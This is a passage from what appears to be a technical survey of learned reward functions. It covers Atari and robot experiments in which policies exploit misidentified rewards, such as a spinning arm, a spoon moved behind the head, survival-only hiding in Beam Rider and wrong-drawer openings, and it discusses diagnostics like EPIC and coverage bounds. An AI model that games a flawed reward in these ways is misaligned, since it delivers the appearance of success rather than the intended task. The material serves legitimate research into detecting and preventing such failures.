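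The maps that look sensible are also weak evidence that a network learned the intended reward. In Pong, the reward depended mainly on the ball, but that would be true of a reward for winning rallies or for prolonging them. Brown and colleagues concluded from other evidence that this network preferred longer games. In Seaquest, the frame with the highest reward shows a submarine under no immediate threat, and the reward depended mainly on the submarine and nearby enemies. A reward for avoiding death could produce the same map as a reward for fighting well.

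### From a map to a tested explanation

Michaud and colleagues used a small grid game in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. Their learned reward took two images as input, from before and after each move. The true reward depends on both images, because it is 1 only when the agent in the second image covers the goal's position in the first. But the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image.

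They guessed that the network output 0 if a goal block was visible in the second image and 1 if none was, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested this guess on images the game would never produce. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goals on the screen, the output was a large negative number.

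The reward was wrong, but it still trained good policies. In a version of the game with two goals, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for anything else. Reaching a goal was still the best option, so policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. The researchers point out that the learned reward would fail badly in a game with an object that deletes goal blocks, because it would send the agent to that object. A saliency map can't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one because it treats every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number doesn't change the policy, but swapping the best state with the second-best may change it completely.

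Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested how far saliency maps can explain behavior. They applied the same kinds of map to policies rather than reward networks. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, possibly because the policy used the score to track its position along a memorized route. While the policy played, the researchers changed the displayed score by resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

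Under all four changes, the saliency of the display stayed close to its original pattern over the first 1,000 steps. The policy's play got worse by different amounts, and it got worst under the changes that made the score jump around. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in game reward were between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant. The saliency maps therefore correctly showed that the policy used the display, but not how it used the display or how much its play depended on it.

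Atrey and colleagues also tested the popular claim that Breakout agents aim the ball at tunnels through the wall. When they moved the tunnel to another part of the wall, the saliency did not follow it consistently. They also surveyed how researchers use saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

By this standard, the Seaquest result of Michaud and colleagues is solid evidence that the reward depended on the display, because removing the display changed the output. The T-REX maps are only a source of hypotheses, since Brown and colleagues did not alter the games to test them.

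### What T-REX hid from the reward network

Brown and colleagues masked (blanked out) the score and the number of lives in every game, both when fitting the reward and when using it to train the policy. In four games they hid other displays as well:

| Game | Also hidden |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | sector number, number of enemy ships left |
| Enduro | bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race |
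| Hero | power level, inventory |
| Seaquest | number of divers found, oxygen meter |

Masking the score was meant to keep the network from learning to look only at the score, for example by counting its digits. A digit-counting reward could fit the demonstrations and still extrapolate badly. In Beam Rider, where the best demonstration scored 1,332, it would give the same value to every score from 1,000 to 9,999.

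Masking the score also makes the experiment a fair test. The display shows the true reward, so a network that can read it may be able to rank trajectories without learning anything about the game. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend removing the display from Atari tests, since real tasks rarely show the true reward.

The T-REX paper reports no run without the masks, so it does not show that they prevented any exploit. The 2017 experiments that trained Atari agents on human comparisons also blacked out the score in all seven games, and none of the several training variants they compared restored it. Some researchers have removed distracting features in simpler simulated tasks and measured the effect, but no one seems to have trained a reward on ranked Atari play with and without the masks. The Seaquest runs of Michaud and colleagues come closest, but they removed the display only after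 training the reward network, so they show how much the network depended on the display but not what it would have learned without it.

### Cues that remain after masking

Designers can mask only the cues they think of, and the two Atari projects masked different ones. In Seaquest, the 2017 experiments hid only the score, while the T-REX team also hid the oxygen meter and the diver count. In Enduro, the 2017 experiments hid the speedometer. The T-REX team hid the car's position in the race but left the odometer visible, which goes up whenever the car moves, whether or not it passes anyone. The saliency maps show that the odometer affected the T-REX reward both when the car was passing others and when it was falling behind.

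Sometimes the rest of the screen contains the same information as the masked display. In Breakout, each brick is worth a fixed number of points, so the gaps in the wall show the score even when the digits are hidden.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found evidence that a learned reward used this cue. They took the preference data that Brown and colleagues collected for Breakout and Beam Rider, kept the score masked, and fitted a small decision tree instead of a standard network. Each internal node computes the probability of sending a frame left or right, and each leaf holds a reward between 0 and 1. To find out what a node had learned, they looked at the frames it sent left and right with the highest probability.

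The Breakout tree rewarded screens with more bricks missing, and there was no sign that it recognized the ball hitting a brick. The number of missing bricks is a spurious correlate that works well in practice, because the only way to remove bricks is to hit them. Policies trained on the best version of the tree scored 83.5 on average, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The reward could fail later in the game, though, because a new wall appears when the player clears the old one, and the reward would then fall to its lowest level just as the player succeeds. A policy that never clears a wall would not have this problem.

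The Beam Rider tree had a more obvious error. It gave a reward of 1 to frames where a shot was about to hit an enemy, and 0 to frames where the shot had hit. A yellow flash marks each destroyed enemy, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown think the tree associated the flash with dying. The T-REX team had masked the number of lives, but the flash still signaled a lost life and made it easy to confuse with a successful hit.

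Kalra and Brown then trained policies on both the tree and a standard T-REX network, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original T-REX work. In Beam Rider, policies from various training runs on both rewards moved to one edge of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing. The T-REX policies averaged 323.1 over ten runs, less than half of the average demonstration's 686.0. The original T-REX result of 3,335.7 is not directly comparable because it was the best of three runs with the other algorithm, but ten runs give a better idea of how often training goes wrong. They do not report these policies' returns under the learned rewards, so weak optimization may explain part of the low scores, although one would expect hiding from a reward that is never negative and gives nothing for a kill.

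In these runs, T-REX produced an apparent survival exploit with the score and lives masked. Masking cannot remove a bias toward survival, because a constant reward per step does not depend on the screen.

Masking also can't help if the network overlooks something that matters. Kalra and Brown show this in CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole while staying within a section of track. They ranked random runs by the true reward, but in those runs the pole nearly always fell long before the cart left the track. The reward tree therefore learned to score the pole's angle but found no clear limit on the cart's position. Policies trained on the tree scored between 190.9 and 200 out of 200 when the cart started near the center, but less than 9 when it started at the edge of the track, where policies trained on the true reward scored 172.0. The gap was visible in the tree's structure before any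 reinforcement learning, but fixing it required more varied data, which masking can't supply.

Kalra and Brown's trees are easy to read only when they are small, and the most readable version, which uses a single leaf for each frame, often trained worse policies. A tree fitted to the same data as the T-REX network is also a different function, so the network may not make the same errors.

### When a mask hides something that matters

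In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface before it runs out of air. The masks hid the oxygen meter from the T-REX reward network, so it could learn only indirectly to value surfacing more when air was low, for example from what happens on the screen when the submarine runs out. In Hero, the masks hid the character's power level and inventory, and in Enduro they hid the car's position in the race, which is close to what the player is trying to improve. Hiding these displays stops the network from using them as shortcuts, but also from using them correctly. Brown and colleagues report no experiments that measure how much this harms the learned reward.

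In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm incorrect masks do in a different setting. They trained rewards for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, using demonstrations paired with instructions but no rankings. The network received 19 numbers describing positions and rotations, and a mask marked which of them mattered for a given instruction, such as staying away from the laptop.

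They compared a network with no mask, one that set the irrelevant numbers to zero, and one trained with an extra penalty. The penalty on a state $s$ is

$$\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\left|\hat r(s^{(j)}) - \hat r(s)\right|$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it is not, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to number $j$. This is almost the same quantity that a saliency map plots. The training pushes it toward zero for the inputs that should not matter, but the network can still use one of those inputs if the demonstrations give strong enough evidence for it.

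With correct masks, both methods predicted preferences between new trajectories better than the network with no mask. When a language model wrote the masks from the instructions, it introduced errors. Setting inputs to zero then worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty still worked well. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the masks sometimes zeroed relevant inputs, which the network then could not learn to use. This test measured how well the reward chose among existing trajectories. It did not train a policy to search for errors in the reward, so it provides little evidence about whether either kind of masking prevents exploits.

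Blanking the score is therefore a reasonable precaution in Atari, since the designer knows exactly where it is and the learned reward should not depend on it. Blanking is harder to justify for displays such as the oxygen meter, which are both shortcuts and part of the task. A penalty like the one Hwang and colleagues used might suit those displays better, but no one appears to have tried one on rewards learned from ranked Atari play.

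### Inspecting reward models since 2025

Most recent work on interpreting learned rewards concerns language models, where a reward model learns to score responses from pairs that people have compared. Several groups use sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into a few active features that people can often interpret. *SAFER* (2025) applies them to reward models and notes that earlier research had used them mainly to study text generation. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so users can trace each score to a few features. The reward model trains with the same Bradley-Terry loss as T-REX.

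*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks which objects affect an agent's decisions over the course of training. In a modified version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents kept paying attention to that ball. The method could help reveal that a policy is pursuing an unintended strategy, but it examines the policy, so it requires training one first.

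*SteerRM* (2026) describes the closest counterpart to masking, a method that acts inside the network instead of on its input. It aims to stop a reward model from favoring responses because of their formatting. The method generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features during scoring. It requires no retraining, so a designer could correct a bias discovered after training. But the designer must first suspect the bias to write pairs that expose it.

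## Controlled experiments on spurious features

The Atari studies show that learned rewards can go wrong, but they did not vary one factor at a time, and it is hard to tell which cues a network has learned from pixels alone. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) instead used simulated robots. Its reward networks received a short list of named measurements, and the researchers knew which of these the true reward used. The paper studied *reward misidentification*, in which a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but yields a poor policy when optimized. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls a similar failure reward confusion.

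Tien and colleagues describe two ways a reward network can learn a spurious correlation. It can rely on a nuisance variable, such as the speed of an arm, that correlates with good performance in the training data but has no effect on the true reward. It can also rely on a feature that does affect the true reward, but learn a relationship between the two that holds only in the training data. Masking can hide nuisance variables, but it can't correct a mistake about a feature that the reward needs.

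### Three robot tasks and 324 ranked recordings

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. The reward network for Reacher received 13 numbers, and the true reward uses five of them. The networks for Feeding and Itch Scratching received 40 and 42 numbers, and the true rewards use 19 each. The rest, such as joint angles and the position of the patient's head, are *distractor features*.

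For each task, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at every step. They varied $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the recordings ranged from expert to fully random behavior. They compared every pair of recordings by true return, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs for sets of 40, 120 and 324 recordings.

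The team then trained a small network on these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss as T-REX. They tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new recordings, froze it, and trained a policy on its reward for 1 million steps. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

The largest dataset is a ranking of 324 recordings, 27 times as many as T-REX had. It also includes the expert's noise-free runs, so a policy could succeed without outperforming the best demonstration. The paper models each task as lasting a fixed number of steps, which rules out the survival bias that affected the Atari rewards.

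### Accurate predictions and failed policies

The table shows the results with 52,326 pairs. Each "expert" column refers to a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return: trained policy | Learned return: expert | True return: trained policy | True return: expert | Success: trained policy | Success: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
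| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the failed policy earned a higher return than the expert under the learned reward. Reinforcement learning therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, but the reward itself was wrong.

More data raised test accuracy but did not reliably improve the policies. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2% to 96.6% across the three dataset sizes, while the true return went from −13.3 to −11.9 to −42.7. In Itch Scratching, the policies never succeeded in more than 1.3% of trials. Only Feeding improved steadily, with success rates of 5.7%, 43.7% and 60.3%. In Lunar Lander, a fourth task with a simulated spacecraft, the best of the three average true returns was −747, compared with 179 for the expert, despite 94.3% test accuracy.

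HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal must run fast, was the exception. With 780 pairs it followed the usual pattern, and the learned reward gave the trained policy a higher return (1,608) than the expert (1,101). With 7,140 pairs the two were almost equal, at 684 and 676. With 52,326 pairs the learned reward correctly ranked the expert (816) above the trained policy (191). The trained policy's true return still fell from 2,968 to 1,237 between the medium and large datasets, but the learned returns suggest that a worse reward was not the cause. Tien and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning failed there and that more careful tuning would probably have fixed it. They attribute the good reward to the simplicity of the task, since the preferences depend almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

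### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

To find out what the networks had learned, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the reward with respect to each input at each step. The gradient's sign shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the reward, which the maps of the Atari networks do not show. They also recorded how widely each feature varied while the trained policy ran.

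The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. High reward was weakly correlated with high joint speed in the training data, and the network had learned a slightly positive gradient for speed. This gradient has little effect while speeds stay in the range seen in training. Suppose the network adds 0.01 to the reward per unit of speed and arms in the training data rarely exceed 5 units. Speed then rarely adds more than 0.05 per step in that data, but an arm spinning at 100 units would get 1 per step from speed alone.

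The network had also learned to reward one of the two torques, which the true reward penalizes, and to reward moving away from the target along one axis. It still correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach. The test pairs did not cover how it would rate a folded arm spinning far faster than in any recording.

In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon toward the patient's head and then behind it. The relevant feature here is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use. Write $d$ for this position along the front-to-back axis, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, $-\lvert d \rvert$. In front of the mouth, $-\lvert d \rvert$ equals $d$, so a network that simply rewards larger $d$ fits perfectly there:

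| Spoon position | $d$ | Distance term in the true reward | Reward that grows with $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Just in front | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The gradient for this feature stayed positive when it should have turned negative once the spoon passed the mouth. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the data contained few examples from behind the head to correct the error.

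In Itch Scratching, the network made both kinds of error. It learned a signed difference instead of a distance, and it gave too much weight to two of the commands that move the arm's joints. The robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

The failure with the spoon behind the head resembles the suspected error in Pong, where longer games indicate better play only among players who lose. In both cases, a quantity rises with quality throughout the data, but its best value is near the edge of the data, and increasing it further makes performance worse. Forward speed in HalfCheetah has no such turning point, which may be why extrapolating it was safe.

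### Comparing a learned reward with the true one directly

Tien and colleagues used two measures to study why accurate rewards failed. One is the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is computed in two steps. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced it to compare reward functions without training a policy.

The first step removes *potential shaping*, a bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that scores states. Such a bonus pays the agent for entering a promising state and takes the payment back when it leaves, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. To cancel it, EPIC first finds $m(s)$, the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a randomly drawn state. Write $\bar m$ for the average of $m(s)$ over randomly drawn states. EPIC then replaces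 each reward $R$ with

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

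The EPIC distance between two rewards can depend heavily on the coverage distribution, the set of transitions on which they are compared. The paper that introduced EPIC tests this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot in a maze, where it gives more reward than the real goal. On random play, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. On a mixture of random and expert play, which reached the spot, Mirage's distance was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for policies trained on the preference reward.

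A theorem in the same paper explains this. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, the true return lost by following the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here $K$ must be large enough that $K$ times the frequency of each transition in the coverage distribution is at least its frequency under either policy. If either policy visits a transition that the coverage distribution lacks, no finite $K$ meets this condition and the bound gives no guarantee.

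*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step combines randomly drawn states and actions, so it evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type can guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible policies. EPIC also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step, since the extra terms $c + \gamma c - c - \gamma c$ cancel. That is right for a task that never ends, but Atari games do end, so such a constant can determine whether hiding or scoring earns more total reward. EPIC would therefore give a distance of zero between two rewards that differ only in a survival bonus.

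The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \mathbf{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as $p$ puts more weight where $q$ has little. Tien and colleagues estimated it between the states and actions in the reward's training data and those that the trained policy visited. They took 50 trajectories from each source, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and used its log-odds to estimate $\log(p/q)$. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so they added the values in both directions. The sum measures how far the policy moved from the data, but not whether the move was harmful.

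### Closer on the data, farther on the policy's behavior

The team calculated EPIC distances between learned and true rewards twice, once on the reward's training data and once on the data that a policy produced during reinforcement learning:

| Factor | Learned reward | Distance on training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | layers of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
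| Network size | three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Label noise (Feeding) | correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Label noise (Feeding) | noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Hidden features (Feeding) | all features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Hidden features (Feeding) | some features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The rewards learned by the larger network and by the network trained on noisy labels were both closer to the true reward on the training data but farther from it on the policy's data, where the larger network's reward had almost no correlation with the true one. But the differences for label noise are only about 0.03, and the paper gives no measure of spread. The distances also depend on whose behavior produced the data. In two comparisons, the reward learned with correct labels and all features is 0.165 from the true reward on training data, but its distance on policy data is 0.130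 in one and 0.309 in the other, probably because different policies produced that data.

### Five factors

Removing all the distractor features from Reacher greatly improved the policy. When the team removed them a few at a time, performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. Validation and test accuracy also improved slightly, so the training data contained some evidence that the distractors were irrelevant. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the main error involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

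**Size of the reward network.** Larger reward networks steadily improved the learned policy only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose with network size at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. On small datasets, larger networks generally did worse.

**Label noise.** The team simulated imperfect human judges by changing the Bradley-Terry probability to

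$$P(\tau_A \prec \tau_B) = \frac{e^{\beta G_B}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ the true reward at step $t$. A perfect judge has an infinite $\beta$. They tested a judge with $\beta = 1$, who makes errors mostly on close calls, a shortsighted judge with $\gamma = 0.99$, who gives less weight to earlier steps, a judge who skips pairs in which both trajectories are bad, and one who picks the wrong answer 10% of the time.

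All four kinds of noise hurt the policies while test accuracy stayed high. Rewards learned from the judge with $\beta = 1$ and from the judge who skips pairs matched or exceeded the test accuracy of rewards learned from perfect labels, but the policies trained on them were far worse. One group of models reached 99.5% validation accuracy but gave worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. The $\beta = 1$ judge mislabeled less than 3% of pairs, far fewer than the crowd workers in the T-REX study did, although the workers' errors may have followed a different pattern.

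**Hidden causal features.** In one version of Feeding, the reward network could not see what happened to the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also lacked this information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed only for learning the reward. In this case, the EPIC distance on the training data did indicate a problem: it was 0.684, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. The KL divergence also rose from 4.7 to 45.7.

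The 0.973 in this comparison is far above the 0.603 in the main results, though both are for a Feeding reward with access to every relevant feature. The paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but 0.040 is low compared with either figure.

**Complex causal features.** To scratch an itch, the robot must touch the right place, move its tool more than a minimum distance between contacts, and keep the force below a limit. The reward network received all the inputs needed to compute this, including measurements from the previous step. It still failed after the researchers gave it more data, more capacity and perfect labels, and removed the distractors. Performance improved greatly once they added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. They suspect that the network tends to learn simple patterns that hold throughout a trajectory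 rather than a rule that combines several features and applies only in certain situations. The network's gradients stayed roughly constant over time, which supports this explanation.

### Two repairs that did not work

Misidentified rewards usually pushed the policy away from the training data, so Tien and colleagues tried adding a penalty for moving away from it. They trained a classifier in advance to distinguish the training data from the policy's behavior, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a weighted version of that estimate from the learned reward. None of the weights they tried (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) helped, and performance got worse. They believe the agent exploited the classifier as well. The classifier was also a frozen network, so it could be just as wrong about unfamiliar behavior as the reward was. Other forms of penalty may do better.

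In a preliminary trial, Tien and colleagues also collected new data during training. In each round, they recorded ten runs of the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, added the comparisons to the dataset, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still had a very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because comparing a spinning arm with a successful reach should teach the network that spinning is bad. It also conflicts with the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, where regular retraining on new labels prevented persistent reward hacking. The robot trial made only brief updates to an existing network, which may not have been enough to undo what it had learned, but Tien and colleagues did not test this.

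### What carries over to Atari

Both these experiments and the main T-REX runs took their labels from the true reward, so simulated labels are not a major difference between them. The recordings are also comparable. On Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that their noise-injected recordings led to similar or better policies compared with snapshots of a learning agent, the source of T-REX's demonstrations.

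The inputs differ much more, because an Atari reward network takes whole screens as input, and these contain far more possible spurious correlates than 13 or 42 numbers. Nobody can list them all and remove them one by one, as the team did in Reacher. Pixels also make it harder to learn a combined condition such as a successful scratch. On the other hand, the robot tasks require precise control, while many Atari games reward doing more of the same thing, as HalfCheetah rewards forward speed.

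The failure rates in the robot experiments therefore don't transfer to T-REX. T-REX usually outscored its best demonstration, while the robot policies fell far short of experts whose behavior was in the training data. The scores are also hard to compare because the robot results are averages over three seeds and the T-REX scores come from the best of three runs. But in both settings, high accuracy on held-out rankings is weak evidence of a good reward, even with hundreds of times as many pairs as the 66 in T-REX.

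### Follow-ups since 2025

Later experiments introduced spurious correlations deliberately. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same color, so size and color predicted the labels equally well. When the researchers swapped the colors, the accuracy of a standard Bradley-Terry reward with image inputs fell from 83.3% to 16.7% on picking up the larger cube, and from 100% to 5.3% on pulling it. Accuracy far below 50% means the network had mostly learned color. With a compact list of measurements instead of images, accuracy on the picking task fell only to 54%, which suggests that images make the problem worse.

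More data of the same kind helped little. When the researchers trained one reward on two tasks and increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, its accuracy on the picking task after the color swap rose only from 57.3% to 69.3%. To address this, they attached a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation, and training pushes the network to predict the preference from that direction. With 1,000 comparisons per task, adding the reasons raised accuracy after the swap from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

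In a separate set of tasks, accuracy on a new task correlated strongly with the success of policies trained on the reward (a Pearson correlation of 0.924). But those policies learned from a fixed dataset, so they had less opportunity to find errors in the reward than the policies that Tien and colleagues trained by trial and error. The reasons were also synthetic and always correct.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a system that looks for features the demonstrations leave underspecified and requests new demonstrations that focus on them. A language model first excludes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. With simulated human feedback, the targeted requests improved reward learning.

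Researchers who train language models face the same problem with features such as the length or style of a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate these from the factors that should determine the reward, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training examples designed to distinguish causal from spurious attributes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a puzzle in which the model must pick the odd one out of five foods. If four of the five are always fruits during training, the rule "not a fruit" works as well as "different from the others". Reward models trained on these puzzles often scored about 20% on other categories, the same as guessing.

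Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that a rise in the true success rate can hide a rise in one kind of failure. They trained robot policies on Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction, and told the robot to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

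Robometer gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one 85% of the time. But most failures barely moved a drawer and were easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving far from its starting point $\pi_0$. The optimal policy gives each trajectory $\tau$ the probability

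$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Under light optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so the formula predicts that both should increase.

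Designers can use this as a check before training. They run the initial policy a few hundred times, label each outcome, and see whether any recognizable kind of failure scores above the outcomes it competes with. In a second task, where a robot had to stack the correct cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training in that arrangement raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, while training in the other two eliminated them. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label, so it would probably have missed the spinning arm.

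## Why low error on the ranked data does not protect the policy

The learned rewards in the robot experiments predicted more than 90% of held-out preferences correctly, yet most policies that maximized them failed. Test accuracy reflects how good a reward is on average over situations like those in the data, but training moves a policy toward situations that the reward overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem for the reward models used to train language models.

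### Average error and the distribution ratio

A policy's *state distribution* gives the share of its time that it spends in each state, with less weight on later steps:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's return is

$$J(\pi \mid R) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R(s)$$

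Let $\epsilon(s)$ again be the difference between the learned reward $\hat R$ and the true reward $R^*$, and let $d_D$ be the distribution of states in the ranked data. The average error on the data is $\bar\epsilon = \sum_s d_D(s)\,|\epsilon(s)|$. To get the average error under a new policy, multiply and divide each term by $d_D(s)$:

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,|\epsilon(s)| = \sum_s d_D(s)\,\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_D(s)}\,|\epsilon(s)| \;\le\; C_\pi\,\bar\epsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_D(s)}$$

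The error under the new policy can therefore be up to $C_\pi$ times the error on the ranked data. Researchers call the ratio $C_\pi$ a coverage or concentrability coefficient. The constant $K$ in the EPIC theorem plays the same role, and the KL divergence that Tien and colleagues measured is the average of the logarithm of this ratio.

A policy's *regret* is the true return that it gives up compared with the best policy $\pi^*$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward, its regret splits into three differences:

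$$\big[J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\pi^* \mid \hat R)\big] + \big[J(\pi^* \mid \hat R) - J(\hat\pi \mid \hat R)\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi \mid \hat R) - J(\hat\pi \mid R^*)\big]$$

The middle difference is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat R$. The other two are errors of the learned reward under one policy each, so

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi}}{1-\gamma}\;\bar\epsilon$$

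Suppose the data contain 1,000 states in equal shares, and the learned reward is correct in 999 of them and 10 too high in the last. The average error on the data is 0.01. A policy that stays in the bad state spends all its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, so the average error on its states is 1,000 times as large, or 10 per step. If the bad state's true reward is 0 and perfect play earns 1 point per step, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the policy has a learned return of 1,000 and a true return of 0. Perfect play has a return of 100 under both rewards.

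A lower average error does not necessarily protect the policy. If the bad state made up one millionth of the data, the average error would be 0.00001, but the policy would still gain 10 false points per step. If the state were missing from the data, the average error would be zero and the ratio infinite.

The rules of the game can limit the damage. If no policy can spend more than one step in 50 in the bad state, the ratio is at most 20 and the false gain is at most 0.2 points per step, so a policy would give up at most 0.2 true points per step to get it. Errors are therefore most dangerous in states where a policy can stay, such as the gap between two firing lanes in Beam Rider.

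The ratio also falls when the data include the policy's own play. If a tenth of the data comes from the policy, the ratio cannot exceed 10 in any state. But retraining the reward on that data leads to a new policy with a different ratio, for which this limit may not hold.

### Theorems for rewards learned from preferences

Rankings constrain the totals of trajectories, not the reward in each state, so the argument needs some changes. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes them for a learner with a fixed set of compared trajectories, each $H$ steps long. Write $g(\tau)$ for the learned total of a trajectory minus its true total, and $\mu$ for the policy that produced the data. A step in the paper's regret proof shows that

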